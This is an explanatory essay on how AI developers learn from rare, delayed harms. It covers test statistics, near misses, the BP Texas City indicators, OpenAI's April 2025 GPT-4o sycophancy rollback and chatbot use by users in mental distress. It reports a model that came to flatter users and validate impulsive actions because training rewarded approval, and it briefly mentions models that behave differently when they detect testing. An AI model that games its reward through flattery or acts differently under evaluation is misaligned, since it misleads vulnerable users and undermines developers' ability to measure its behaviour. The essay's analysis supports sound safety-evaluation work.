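# How AI developers learn from safety evaluations when harms are rare and delayed

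## What makes rare and delayed harms hard to learn from

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can behave harmfully, or will when given the chance. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run these tests before releasing a new model. A tester might ask the model for help with a weapon, write to it as a user in distress, or give it a programming task that it could finish by breaking a rule. The results help the company decide whether to release the model, and with what safeguards.

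A developer learns whether its tests were any good only when people use the model. It learns about common faults quickly. If a chatbot gets one sum in twenty wrong, users complain within hours, and engineers compare the complaints with their own scores and add the missed sums to the next round of tests. Serious harms are usually harder to learn from. They may occur once in a million conversations, come to light months later, and have causes in the model, the product around it and the user's own life. A developer therefore has little experience to help it improve its tests for these harms, and some of that experience is misleading. People in aviation, medicine and oil refining faced the same problem long before AI companies did, and researchers who study organisations have described the mistakes people make in this situation.

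### The feedback loop

A feedback loop runs from a prediction or decision, through its observed outcome, to a changed practice. For an AI developer it has six steps: predict, decide, deploy, observe, attribute and revise. Suppose a company worries that its chatbot will give dangerous advice on combining medicines. Its testers hold a few thousand trial conversations and use them to predict how often this will happen in real use. Managers decide whether that rate is acceptable. The company deploys the model and tries to observe what happens. It can seldom see the outcome it cares about, since a person who falls ill after a bad answer may never tell the company, so it watches a proxy, which is something measurable that stands in for that outcome. For example, the share of users who press a thumbs-up button is a proxy for whether the chatbot helped them. If the proxy changes or a bad case surfaces,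 the next step is attribution, which means working out which of several changes or safeguards caused or prevented an outcome. Finally, the company revises its tests, training or release rules, and repeats the loop with the next model.

All of this requires somebody to keep the prediction and later compare it with the outcome, which organisations sometimes fail to do. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, a review of how firms and agencies learn from experience, give the example of capital investments whose projected returns nobody compares with the realised ones.

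Rare and delayed harms are hard to learn from, even for a company that keeps careful records. Rare harms are difficult to predict because a test of practical size will usually contain no failures. When harms are delayed, the company has to decide on its next release before it has seen the outcomes of the last one. If a harm has several causes, a developer may observe it and still not know which of its own choices to change. And if a developer holds a model back, it can't observe the outcome that would show whether that decision was right.

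### What a clean test result allows

The damage from rarity is easy to calculate. Suppose that a model fails in a certain way with probability p on each use, and that testers run n independent tests without seeing the failure. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. If p is tiny, a clean result is just what one would expect, and as p grows it becomes less and less likely. By convention, statisticians set the upper bound at the value of p for which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

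(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. No failures in n tests leaves a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

With 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If people then use the model 100 million times, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 300,000 failures. The true number may well be far lower, or even zero, but the developer cannot tell from 1,000 clean tests. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 100 million uses, the developer would need 300 million clean tests.

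The same arithmetic makes it hard to check whether a fix worked. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, a round of 1,000 tests has about a 10% chance of showing it even once. If the developer then changes the training, halves the fault's rate, and repeats the 1,000 tests, both rounds will come out clean about 86% of the time. Both rounds would most likely come out clean even if the change did nothing, so two clean rounds are little evidence that the fix worked.

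Safety tests are much more informative when a model completes a dangerous task than when it does not. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) base their argument in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* on this asymmetry. Completing the task shows for certain that the model can do at least that much, but not completing it is only weak evidence that the model cannot, because a different prompt, better tools or further training might have brought the ability out.

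A better statistical method can get more out of the same clean tests only by assuming something about the shape of the distribution, in particular how its rare cases relate to its common ones. In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) studied the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet in the sample. They proved that no method can learn this probability to within a fixed percentage of its true value for every possible distribution. Some methods do estimate rates too low for plain sampling to measure, but their accuracy depends on how well their assumptions hold.

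### Why the evidence expires

The rule of three has assumptions too, and AI testing strains all of them.

The bound holds only if the tests are independent. Testers often write a few scenarios and reword each one many times. If 1,000 prompts are 50 scenarios in 20 wordings each, and the model tends to treat every wording of a scenario alike, the testers have closer to 50 tests than 1,000, and the bound is about 6% instead of 0.3%.

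The test inputs also have to come from the same distribution as production traffic, the real use of a released model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but real-world tasks do not come from that set. Users write longer, stranger and more personal messages than testers think of. A model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Even a perfect copy of real traffic would then give misleading results if some detail revealed the test.

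Calling a test clean also assumes that its output was labeled correctly. A person or another model labels each output as harmful or not, and both make mistakes. If the grader misses half of all failures, 1,000 apparently clean tests support an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate.

Finally, the model has to stay the same, but developers replace their models every few months and often adjust them in between. Even when the model itself doesn't change, changes to the software around it can make an earlier result outdated. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of a class of software flaws. Researchers on a project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies it with tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when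 it could try repeatedly. Anyone who had treated the 5% as a fixed property of the model would have badly underestimated what an attacker could do with it.

Delayed harms are harder to learn from when companies replace their models often. Suppose a harm takes six months to surface and a company releases a new model every four months. When the first reports on one model arrive, its successor has been in use for two months and the company is already testing the model after that. The reports still have some value because successive models resemble one another, but the company usually does not know how similar they are in the respect that led to the harm.

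Levitt and March identified this pattern in organisations generally. Frequent changes make the problem of small samples worse because they alter a situation before anyone has understood it. An organisation that keeps making small changes based on such limited experience is likely to drift at random while believing it is improving. Levitt and March recommend changing less often, or by less at a time, but they add that an organisation that spends longer learning about one arrangement learns less about the others it might have tried. An AI company that waits also leaves a known fault in place while it collects data.

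### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Outcomes can be few and late, and some never exist at all. In a situation called selective labels, people see outcomes only for the cases that a decision let through. Bail is a standard example, because a judge learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them.

A company that blocks a release may have prevented a disaster, or it may have held back a harmless model because of a poor test. It sees no harm afterwards in either case. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a filter refuses a user's request or a rule closes an account. The record of harms can therefore show that tests were too lax but not that they were too strict, although lost sales and annoyed customers are easy to see. Lending and bail systems face the same problem, and could in principle get round it by approving some doubtful cases at random and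 watching what happens. Few people would want an AI company to do that with a model it suspects is dangerous. The remaining option is to release the model to a small group under close watch, which gives some information at lower risk, but about an unusual set of users.

Successful prevention is also hard to see, and this affects how organisations treat the people who do it. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on a decade of research, with more than a dozen case studies of firms trying to improve how they worked, in industries from semiconductors to oil. Most of these firms rewarded staff who rescued a troubled project at the last minute more than staff whose training and maintenance work kept projects out of trouble. The rescuers rose to senior posts and promoted people like themselves.

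Delay helps explain why this lasts. A supervisor who skips preventive maintenance gains output at once and enjoys what Repenning and Sterman call a grace period, because the machines take time to wear. Stopping the line to repair a machine reduces output immediately, and the benefit comes later. Over a single quarter, the supervisor who skipped the work therefore looks better. For very rare events, the comparison stays misleading much longer. If a safeguard prevents an accident that would otherwise happen about once in ten years, then in roughly nine years out of ten the company's record is the same with or without it, apart from its cost.

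### Learning the wrong lesson

People usually try to explain thin evidence rather than suspend judgement. According to the research that Repenning and Sterman draw on, people generally look for a cause close in time and place to its effect, assume there is only one, and underestimate delays. *Putting the individual in the context of the organization* similarly argues that firms are likely to pay more attention to feedback that arrives soon and from nearby than to feedback that arrives later or from further away.

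In a numerical example from Repenning and Sterman, managers need six more hours of productive work per person per week and believe that the staff are slacking, so they apply pressure. The staff find two hours by cutting breaks and idle time, and the other four by dropping training and process improvement, which the managers cannot see. Output rises by six hours' worth, so the managers overestimate their policy's effect on effort by a factor of three and become surer that laziness was the problem. When output later falls because nobody has maintained the process, the cause is months in the past, and the managers apply more pressure. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it retrains a model, rewrites its instructions and adds a filter in a single release, then sees complaints fall. Any of the three changes may have caused the fall, or users with complaints may have left.

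Levitt and March use the term "superstitious learning" for cases where people feel strongly that experience has taught them something but misunderstand how their actions relate to the outcomes. It is common where outcomes depend little on what the organisation does. In very good times, only an exceptionally bad routine leads to failure, so the organisation credits whatever it happens to be doing and becomes attached to routines that it picked early and more or less arbitrarily.

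When harms are rare, a company can see good results however poor its safety tests are. If one release in a hundred would lead to disaster without any testing, a company with worthless tests will still see about ninety-nine good releases in a hundred, and each will seem to confirm slightly that the tests work. Conversely, Levitt and March expect an organisation that fails whatever it does to keep changing its routines in a fruitless search for one that works. A chatbot with a very large number of users may produce an alarming story most weeks under any safety policy, and a company that rewrites its policy after each story would be doing this.

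*Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* provides some evidence of the effect outside the laboratory, from a sample of US bank mergers. The more successful managers believed their previous acquisitions had been, the worse the next merger performed, and the effect grew stronger as managers gained experience. It was weaker where banks had systematically written down what they learned and where their past mergers had been more varied. This is a correlation in one industry. A bank can look at the accounts of every merger it makes, while a developer trying to learn about catastrophic failures has less evidence. The effect may well be stronger for developers as a result, but nobody has measured it.

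People's interests also affect how they interpret events. Levitt and March note that leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on others or circumstances, and that advocates of a policy tend to read its failure as a sign that people did not pursue it vigorously enough. Interests matter even more after a rare and damaging event, because questions of responsibility and legal liability get mixed up with the question of what happened.

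### Studying one event in depth

*Experiencing the Improbable* distinguishes between treating rare events as probabilities to calculate from frequencies and treating them as occasions for making sense of something unusual. The rule of three belongs to the first view, under which a single event is almost useless. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) described two strategies organisations can use to learn from so little.

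One way to learn more from a rare event is to study it in more detail. Investigators of a single accident can collect hundreds of observations, such as who knew what and when, which alarm sounded, what people expected to happen, and which decisions could have been different. They can also ask several groups with different interests how they interpret the same facts. The sample is still one accident, but many of the observations are about how the organisation works, and some of those will also hold on ordinary days.

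The other strategy is to simulate experience by working out what nearly happened or might have happened. The obvious source is near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. They are far more common than accidents, which is why hospitals and airlines have set up schemes for reporting them. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) estimates that in health care they may be 7 to 100 times as frequent as adverse events. The case for using near misses assumes that they share causes with accidents. *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* argues that the same patterns of failure precede near misses and actual harm, and that the outcome depends only on whether some recovery mechanism is present. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) mentions a 1931 version of the idea, in which chance alone separates a near accident from an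 accident.

The lesson of a near miss depends on how the harm was averted. If a nurse caught a wrong dose because the procedure called for a second check, the near miss is partly good news about the procedure, but it is bad news if she just happened to glance at the label. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reserves the term for events in which chance helped avert failure, and argues that organisations find it harder to learn from these than from obvious failures. March and colleagues had noted earlier that each time a pilot avoids a collision, the airline can take it as evidence that collisions are a real danger or that its pilots can handle them.

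An organisation risks reading too much into one story. A hypothetical history may draw on more interpretations than the official account of an accident, and usually less partisan ones, but Levitt and March observe that it also introduces error because it is hypothetical. They list habits of individual judgement that add to the problem: people overestimate the probability of events that occurred, pay little attention to sample size, and assume that big effects must have big causes. An organisation that has just had one dramatic failure is likely to prepare very thoroughly for that failure.

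March and colleagues judged the two strategies by their reliability and validity. *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events*, a historical study of what four parties learned from the 1994 sinking of the ferry Estonia, defines validity as the extent to which people can use a lesson to understand, predict and control, and reliability as the extent to which an understanding is public, stable and shared. The distinction is useful because a company can reach firm agreement about why an incident happened and still be wrong. The best protection is probably to treat the account of a single event as a source of hypotheses. The account can establish that a failure is possible and suggest how it happened, which is enough to design a new test, but finding out how often the failure occurs requires counting.

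### Texas City and the choice of indicators

When a harm is too rare to count, an organisation has to count something else, and a refinery accident shows how badly it can choose. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack, and its vapour ignited and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. BP appointed an independent panel, led by former US Secretary of State James Baker, which reported on all five of the company's US refineries in January 2007.

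The Baker panel separated personal safety, which concerns falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. BP had considerably reduced its personal injury rate and took this as a sign that its process safety was acceptable too. The panel concluded that this inference was mistaken and had given the company false confidence. Good boots and handrails prevent falls, but they don't affect whether a tower's level gauge works. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the explosion, found that the gauge had given operators misleading readings and that a high-level alarm had failed to sound.

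Safety engineers call such measures lagging indicators if they count harm that has already happened, and leading indicators if they measure conditions that precede harm. The injury rate was a good lagging indicator for injuries. A count of past explosions is hardly any use to a single refinery, because by the calculation behind the rule of three, twenty years without an explosion are compatible with an annual chance of about one in seven. Useful leading indicators would have included overdue inspections, alarms that failed when tested, and startups in which the liquid rose above its limit. Some of this evidence existed. The Chemical Safety Board found that the same stack had released flammable material on eight earlier occasions and that the liquid level was usually high when workers restarted the unit. The Baker panel recommended that BP track leading and lagging indicators of process safety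 together.

Leading indicators such as overdue inspections also have weaknesses. Major explosions are too rare for anyone to check statistically whether overdue inspections predict them at a given plant, so the choice of indicator depends on an argument about mechanism. Staff who face a target for overdue inspections can also meet it by inspecting carelessly. Texas City is also a single case, which people study because it exploded, while no panel investigates refineries with low injury rates and no explosion. The Baker panel's conclusion is convincing because the engineering shows why the work that reduced injuries left the tower as dangerous as before.

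Many figures could play the same role for AI developers as BP's injury rate, such as the share of plainly harmful requests that a model refuses or the share of users who rate its answers highly. Refusals and high ratings are common enough to measure precisely. But either figure is relevant to a rare and serious failure only if what it measures shares causes with that failure. A developer has to argue for that separately, even when the figure is good.

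## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: good metrics, uneasy testers

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update had done well in user trials, but OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release because it praised users without cause and agreed with them too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. When one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot answered that the plan had potential. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's main account of the episode, reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which is dangerous for a user in distress.

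OpenAI had relied on user ratings much as BP had relied on its injury rate. The ratings were precise and improving, but they did not measure what went wrong.

### How OpenAI reviewed an update

In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each one, engineers tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into a single candidate model, which went through several kinds of checks.

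Offline evaluations scored the model's answers to fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. In spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced designers of model behaviour talked to the model and judged whether it responded as it should. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested whether a malicious user could get harmful help and how the model answered some high-stakes questions about suicide and health. Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new model and comparing them with users of the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

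OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, while users complained publicly about the flattery. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

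### How thumbs-up ratings came to reward flattery

During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In the April update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

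A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

frank answer: 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.3w

The frank answer scores higher overall when w is below one third. Above that, the flattering answer does, even though the frank answer's lead on the primary signal hasn't changed.

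Training can increase flattery even if users don't always prefer it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a mathematical analysis of training on human preferences, shows that stronger optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring answers the model could already give. Training can therefore turn a modest bias in the ratings into a much larger bias in the model.

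OpenAI described its explanation that the ratings were to blame as an early assessment. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the company's teams examined the update and similarly concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The best test would be to retrain the model without the new signal and leave everything else the same, but neither account describes such an experiment. The explanation is plausible and fits the theory, but the size of the signal's contribution is unknown.

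### Why testing each change alone was not enough

The update also included fresher data and changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model sycophantic.

Separate tests could miss this, as the same invented numbers show. Suppose two changes each raise the effective weight on user approval by 0.2, starting from 0. With either change alone, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66, so an engineer who tested each separately would approve both. With both changes, the weight is 0.4 and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

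Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on whether another is present. If change A alone adds a to a sycophancy score, and change B alone adds b, the two together add a + b + c, where c is the interaction. Testing A and B separately measures a and b but not c. A developer also can't try every combination, because ten changes make 1,024 combinations and each would need its own training run.

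However, a developer can test the one combination it intends to release, and OpenAI put the combined model through the offline evaluations, the spot checks and the A/B test. An interaction may explain why the model became sycophantic, but not why OpenAI released it. The lack of any deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy does more to explain the release. OpenAI was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

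### The launch decision

OpenAI called the candidate HH internally. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing four employees, that users in A/B tests preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The offline evaluations also generally looked good, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off.

The accounts differ on how clear that warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. One member of the team said that HH felt off, and the reporters describe it as too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Both accounts could be true if the team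 discussed the problem informally but nobody raised it in the formal review.

OpenAI described its choice as whether to withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The company released the update and later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison agreed. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, he wrote that the biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests override the testers' vibe checks.

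Instead of launching or cancelling, the company could also have waited a few days and tested the complaint. It could have written 300 prompts in which a user describes a poor plan or a false belief, collected answers from the old and new models, and asked graders to pick the more flattering answer in each pair without knowing which model wrote it. If the models were equally flattering, the graders would pick each about 150 times. A count of 180 for the new model would be about 3.5 standard deviations above that, too large a difference to attribute to chance. A test this small would be useless for detecting a one-in-a-million failure, but HH's flattery was common enough for users to notice it in a weekend.

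### What a short A/B test can measure

An A/B test is a good way to find out how users react to a change on average and in the short term. The two groups use the product at the same time, so news events and seasonal habits affect both.

The April A/B test was a much weaker check on the new reward, because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to help judge it. A model that had learned to get approval through flattery would do well in both training and testing, so the good A/B result was not independent evidence that the training had worked as intended.

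Short tests can also miss delayed harms. Suppose flattery raises user satisfaction by 2 points in the first week, but this effect falls by 1 point each week as users tire of the praise and act on bad advice. A one-week test would show a gain of 2 points, but the average effect over eight weeks would be a loss of 1.5 points. The test doesn't measure the later weeks, so a developer that extrapolates from it is assuming that the effect lasts. Tracking return visits does not solve this problem, because a user who finds the chatbot useful and a user who has become dependent on it both come back every day. Averages also conceal rare harms. If the update seriously hurt one user in 10,000 and slightly pleased the rest, the average rating would rise.

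OpenAI's short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the failure on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Complaints arrived within two days, so a slow effect cannot explain them, though the change may still be sensible. The A/B test users had presumably met the same flattery, but a thumbs-up button gave them no way to report it separately from their overall opinion of an answer.

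Most users may in fact have liked the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the company's most vocal users hated it, but such users may not be typical. Users' preferences came up again in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less validating model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit of chatbots, recounts that many users had become attached to the old model and complained at once. If users did prefer the update, the A/B test measured their preferences correctly, and OpenAI's mistake was to treat preference as a proxy for benefit.

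Measuring benefit directly requires an outcome other than a rating. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) took this approach in an experiment with novices working on problem-solving tasks. It compared a chatbot that always echoed the user's beliefs with one that corrected mistaken beliefs, and concluded that sycophantic models mislead novices.

### How much a tester's unease is worth

After the episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. The April case seems to support this policy, because the testers were right to be uneasy despite the good metrics. But it is a single warning, and people remember it because it proved correct. To know how much weight such warnings deserve, OpenAI would also need to know how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine.

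A hypothetical calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that 5 in every 100 updates have a serious behavioural fault. Testers flag 80% of the faulty updates (their hit rate) and 20% of the sound ones (their false-alarm rate). Of 100 updates, they correctly flag 4 and wrongly flag 19. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged update is faulty is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%

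With a false-alarm rate of 5% the answer would be about 46%, and with a rate of 50% about 8%.

A good A/B result might not be very reassuring. If 90% of sycophantic updates win their A/B tests because people enjoy flattery, but only 60% of sound updates win, then a win in the example would raise the probability that the update is sycophantic from 17% to about 24%. This assumes the flag and the test result are otherwise unrelated.

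Even if only 17% of flagged updates are faulty, blocking them can be the right policy. Blocking all 23 would stop 4 faults and cause 19 needless delays, which is worthwhile if one fault does more harm than about five such delays. That is easy to believe for a product with hundreds of millions of users and a delay of a few days. So OpenAI's lesson may well be correct even if most flags are false alarms, but it would be a bad lesson if testers object to nearly everything.

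Nobody outside the company knows the real rates, and OpenAI may not know them either. If April's update was one of the five, and the other four were sound and drew no objections from testers, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 53% by the 95% standard used for the rule of three. Blocking flagged updates makes that rate harder to learn, because the company never sees how they would have behaved. It could learn more by having testers record a specific prediction and their confidence in it for every update before they see the A/B results, and later checking those predictions. OpenAI's proposed "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models before launch, could show how updates that testers had doubts about behave in use.

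### The case for fast rollback

One could draw the opposite lesson from April, that developers should rely on fast rollbacks rather than extra review. OpenAI noticed the fault within two days of completing the rollout and had rolled the update back about two days later. Extra review delays every update, including those that repair known faults, whereas a rollback is needed only when an update is bad. In the hypothetical example, a company that can undo a mistake quickly might reasonably release all 23 flagged updates and withdraw the 4 faulty ones. OpenAI accepts that its evaluations will not catch everything and that real use helps it spot problems. Operators of large websites often release and roll back updates in this way, and Willison compared OpenAI's post to a good report on a service outage.

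This argument depends on the fault being obvious and the previous version being sound. HH's flattery was blatant, but the version OpenAI went back to, a March update known internally as GG, had a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of these, and that OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. Since March, Altman and other leaders had been receiving strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, but these early signs of trouble did not lead to a rollback.

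Withdrawal also gets harder as users become attached to a model. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* recounts how OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers after protests, and finally set its retirement for 13 February 2026. Fast rollback worked against a fault that users noticed in a weekend, but a company has much less chance to use it against a milder fault that takes months to recognise. By then, some of the harm may be irreversible.

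### What OpenAI did with its commitments

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, and three months later it published results in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with that model. The results include both an offline test and a measurement on real traffic.

| Model | Offline sycophancy score (lower is better) | Change in prevalence in early A/B tests |
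|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 | baseline |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | down 69% for free users, 75% for paid users |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | not reported |

The offline sycophancy score of gpt-5-main, the direct successor to GPT-4o, is 64% lower than GPT-4o's. This is close to the fall in real traffic, which is some evidence that the offline test reflects what users encounter. But OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and does not explain how much the training score differs from the test score. If the same grader produced both, the model may partly have learned to satisfy the grader, as HH had learned to satisfy users. A low score can also hide a different fault. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), a study of open-weight models, warns that suppressing a user's influence can make a model less reliable if the model also stops updating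 on good reasons. Its steering experiments are preliminary.

The most direct way to check the new evaluation would be to run it on HH, the April update, and GG, the milder March version. OpenAI instead used it to compare GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have caught HH or passed GG.

OpenAI's later system cards report on sycophancy less consistently. The text of the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives no sycophancy score, although it covers newer tests for mental health and emotional reliance. Neither the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) nor *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for ChatGPT's August 2026 models, lists a sycophancy section in its contents. OpenAI may still run the evaluation internally. Willison complained that the GPT-5.1 addendum gave "vanishingly little detail" about what OpenAI's internal benchmarks test.

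The promise of launch blocks is even harder to check, because outsiders can't see that an update was blocked unless OpenAI announces it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment evaluations that can block a model even from internal use. But the company introduced these among its controls on a model with dangerous hacking abilities, and they don't show that it would block an update because of its personality. OpenAI promised alpha testing only "in some cases", and the GPT-5.1 addendum mentions early A/B tests but no alpha phase.

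The August 2026 release shows how OpenAI now handles conflicting measures. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable responses fell from 0.967 for the previous default model to 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in live tests, so it released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the disparity. It again gave more weight to live results, but this time they measured bad responses directly rather than user approval. These results are more reassuring if the live test was large, since OpenAI had warned with GPT-5.1 that rare responses and small A/B tests leave "wide error bars".

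Outsiders can test the released models. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, relaying an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, mentions two such studies. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. Both findings are consistent with OpenAI's claim that its models have improved, but they cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new sycophancy tests, the changed rewards or the many other differences between the models.

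## ChatGPT and users in mental distress

Users took only days to notice ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. Other failures are much harder to see, such as a chatbot agreeing with a man who believes that strangers are sending him coded messages, or answering a suicidal user badly three hours into a conversation. In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often users show signs of such crises and how much its model had improved at responding to them. These estimates describe conversations, and researchers have only begun to measure the harm to users, which often occurs after a conversation ends.

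### Why the harm is hard to trace

In any week, a tiny share of users show signs of a mental health crisis, and presumably fewer are seriously harmed by a chatbot. The harm can also develop slowly. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes two people who allege that ChatGPT manipulated them over several months until they became psychotic. OpenAI has the messages but does not see hospital admissions or deaths, so it may learn of a case only when a relative, a journalist or a lawyer contacts the company.

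It is harder still to attribute a user's psychosis or suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, because people had both long before chatbots existed, and people who are already unwell may turn to one. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him messages about a "mission". He was already in treatment for psychosis when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have kept his delusions going, or his retreat into it may have been a symptom. Other cases have another possible cause, such as drug use. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that such reports can suggest how chatbots might cause or worsen psychosis but cannot establish that they do.

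Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest that harm arises when a user's vulnerabilities and habits of use combine with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. If they are right, removing either the illness or the chatbot might have prevented the harm, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause. A safety evaluation that tests only the model would then miss the user's part in the harm.

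### How many users show signs of a crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap somewhat. A psychiatric case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, converts the 0.07% into 560,000 people, which implies 800 million weekly users. With that many users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people.

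These figures measure prevalence, not harm. Some of these users would have been in crisis without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. To find out whether ChatGPT raises the rate, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it. A weekly figure also doesn't show how many users are affected over a year. If the same people show signs every week, the yearly share is still 0.07%, but if they are different people each week, it could be as high as 3.6%.

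OpenAI warned that because these conversations are so uncommon, "even small differences in how we measure them" can change the figures significantly.

### Why most flags are false

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so a developer has to use an automated detector. Two numbers describe its accuracy: sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags, and specificity, the share of other users it does not flag. OpenAI's post gives neither number for its detector.

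Take an invented detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and run it on a million users. At a prevalence of 0.07%, 700 of them show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector flags 693 of these. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,300, which is 9,993 people. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is

693 / (693 + 9,993) ≈ 6.5%

More than nine in ten flags are false, even though the detector correctly classifies 99% of both affected and unaffected users. This happens because the base rate is low. Unaffected users are so numerous that the 1% wrongly flagged far outnumber the affected users correctly flagged.

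This also explains OpenAI's warning. Counting flags alone would put the prevalence at about 1.07%, roughly 15 times too high. A developer can correct for this by subtracting the expected false flags, but only if it knows the detector's error rates very precisely. Suppose it assumes a specificity of 99%. If the true value is 99.05%, the corrected estimate is 0.02% instead of 0.07%, and if the true value is 98.95%, the estimate is 0.12%. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity, which could result from rewording one definition, would therefore change the estimate sixfold.

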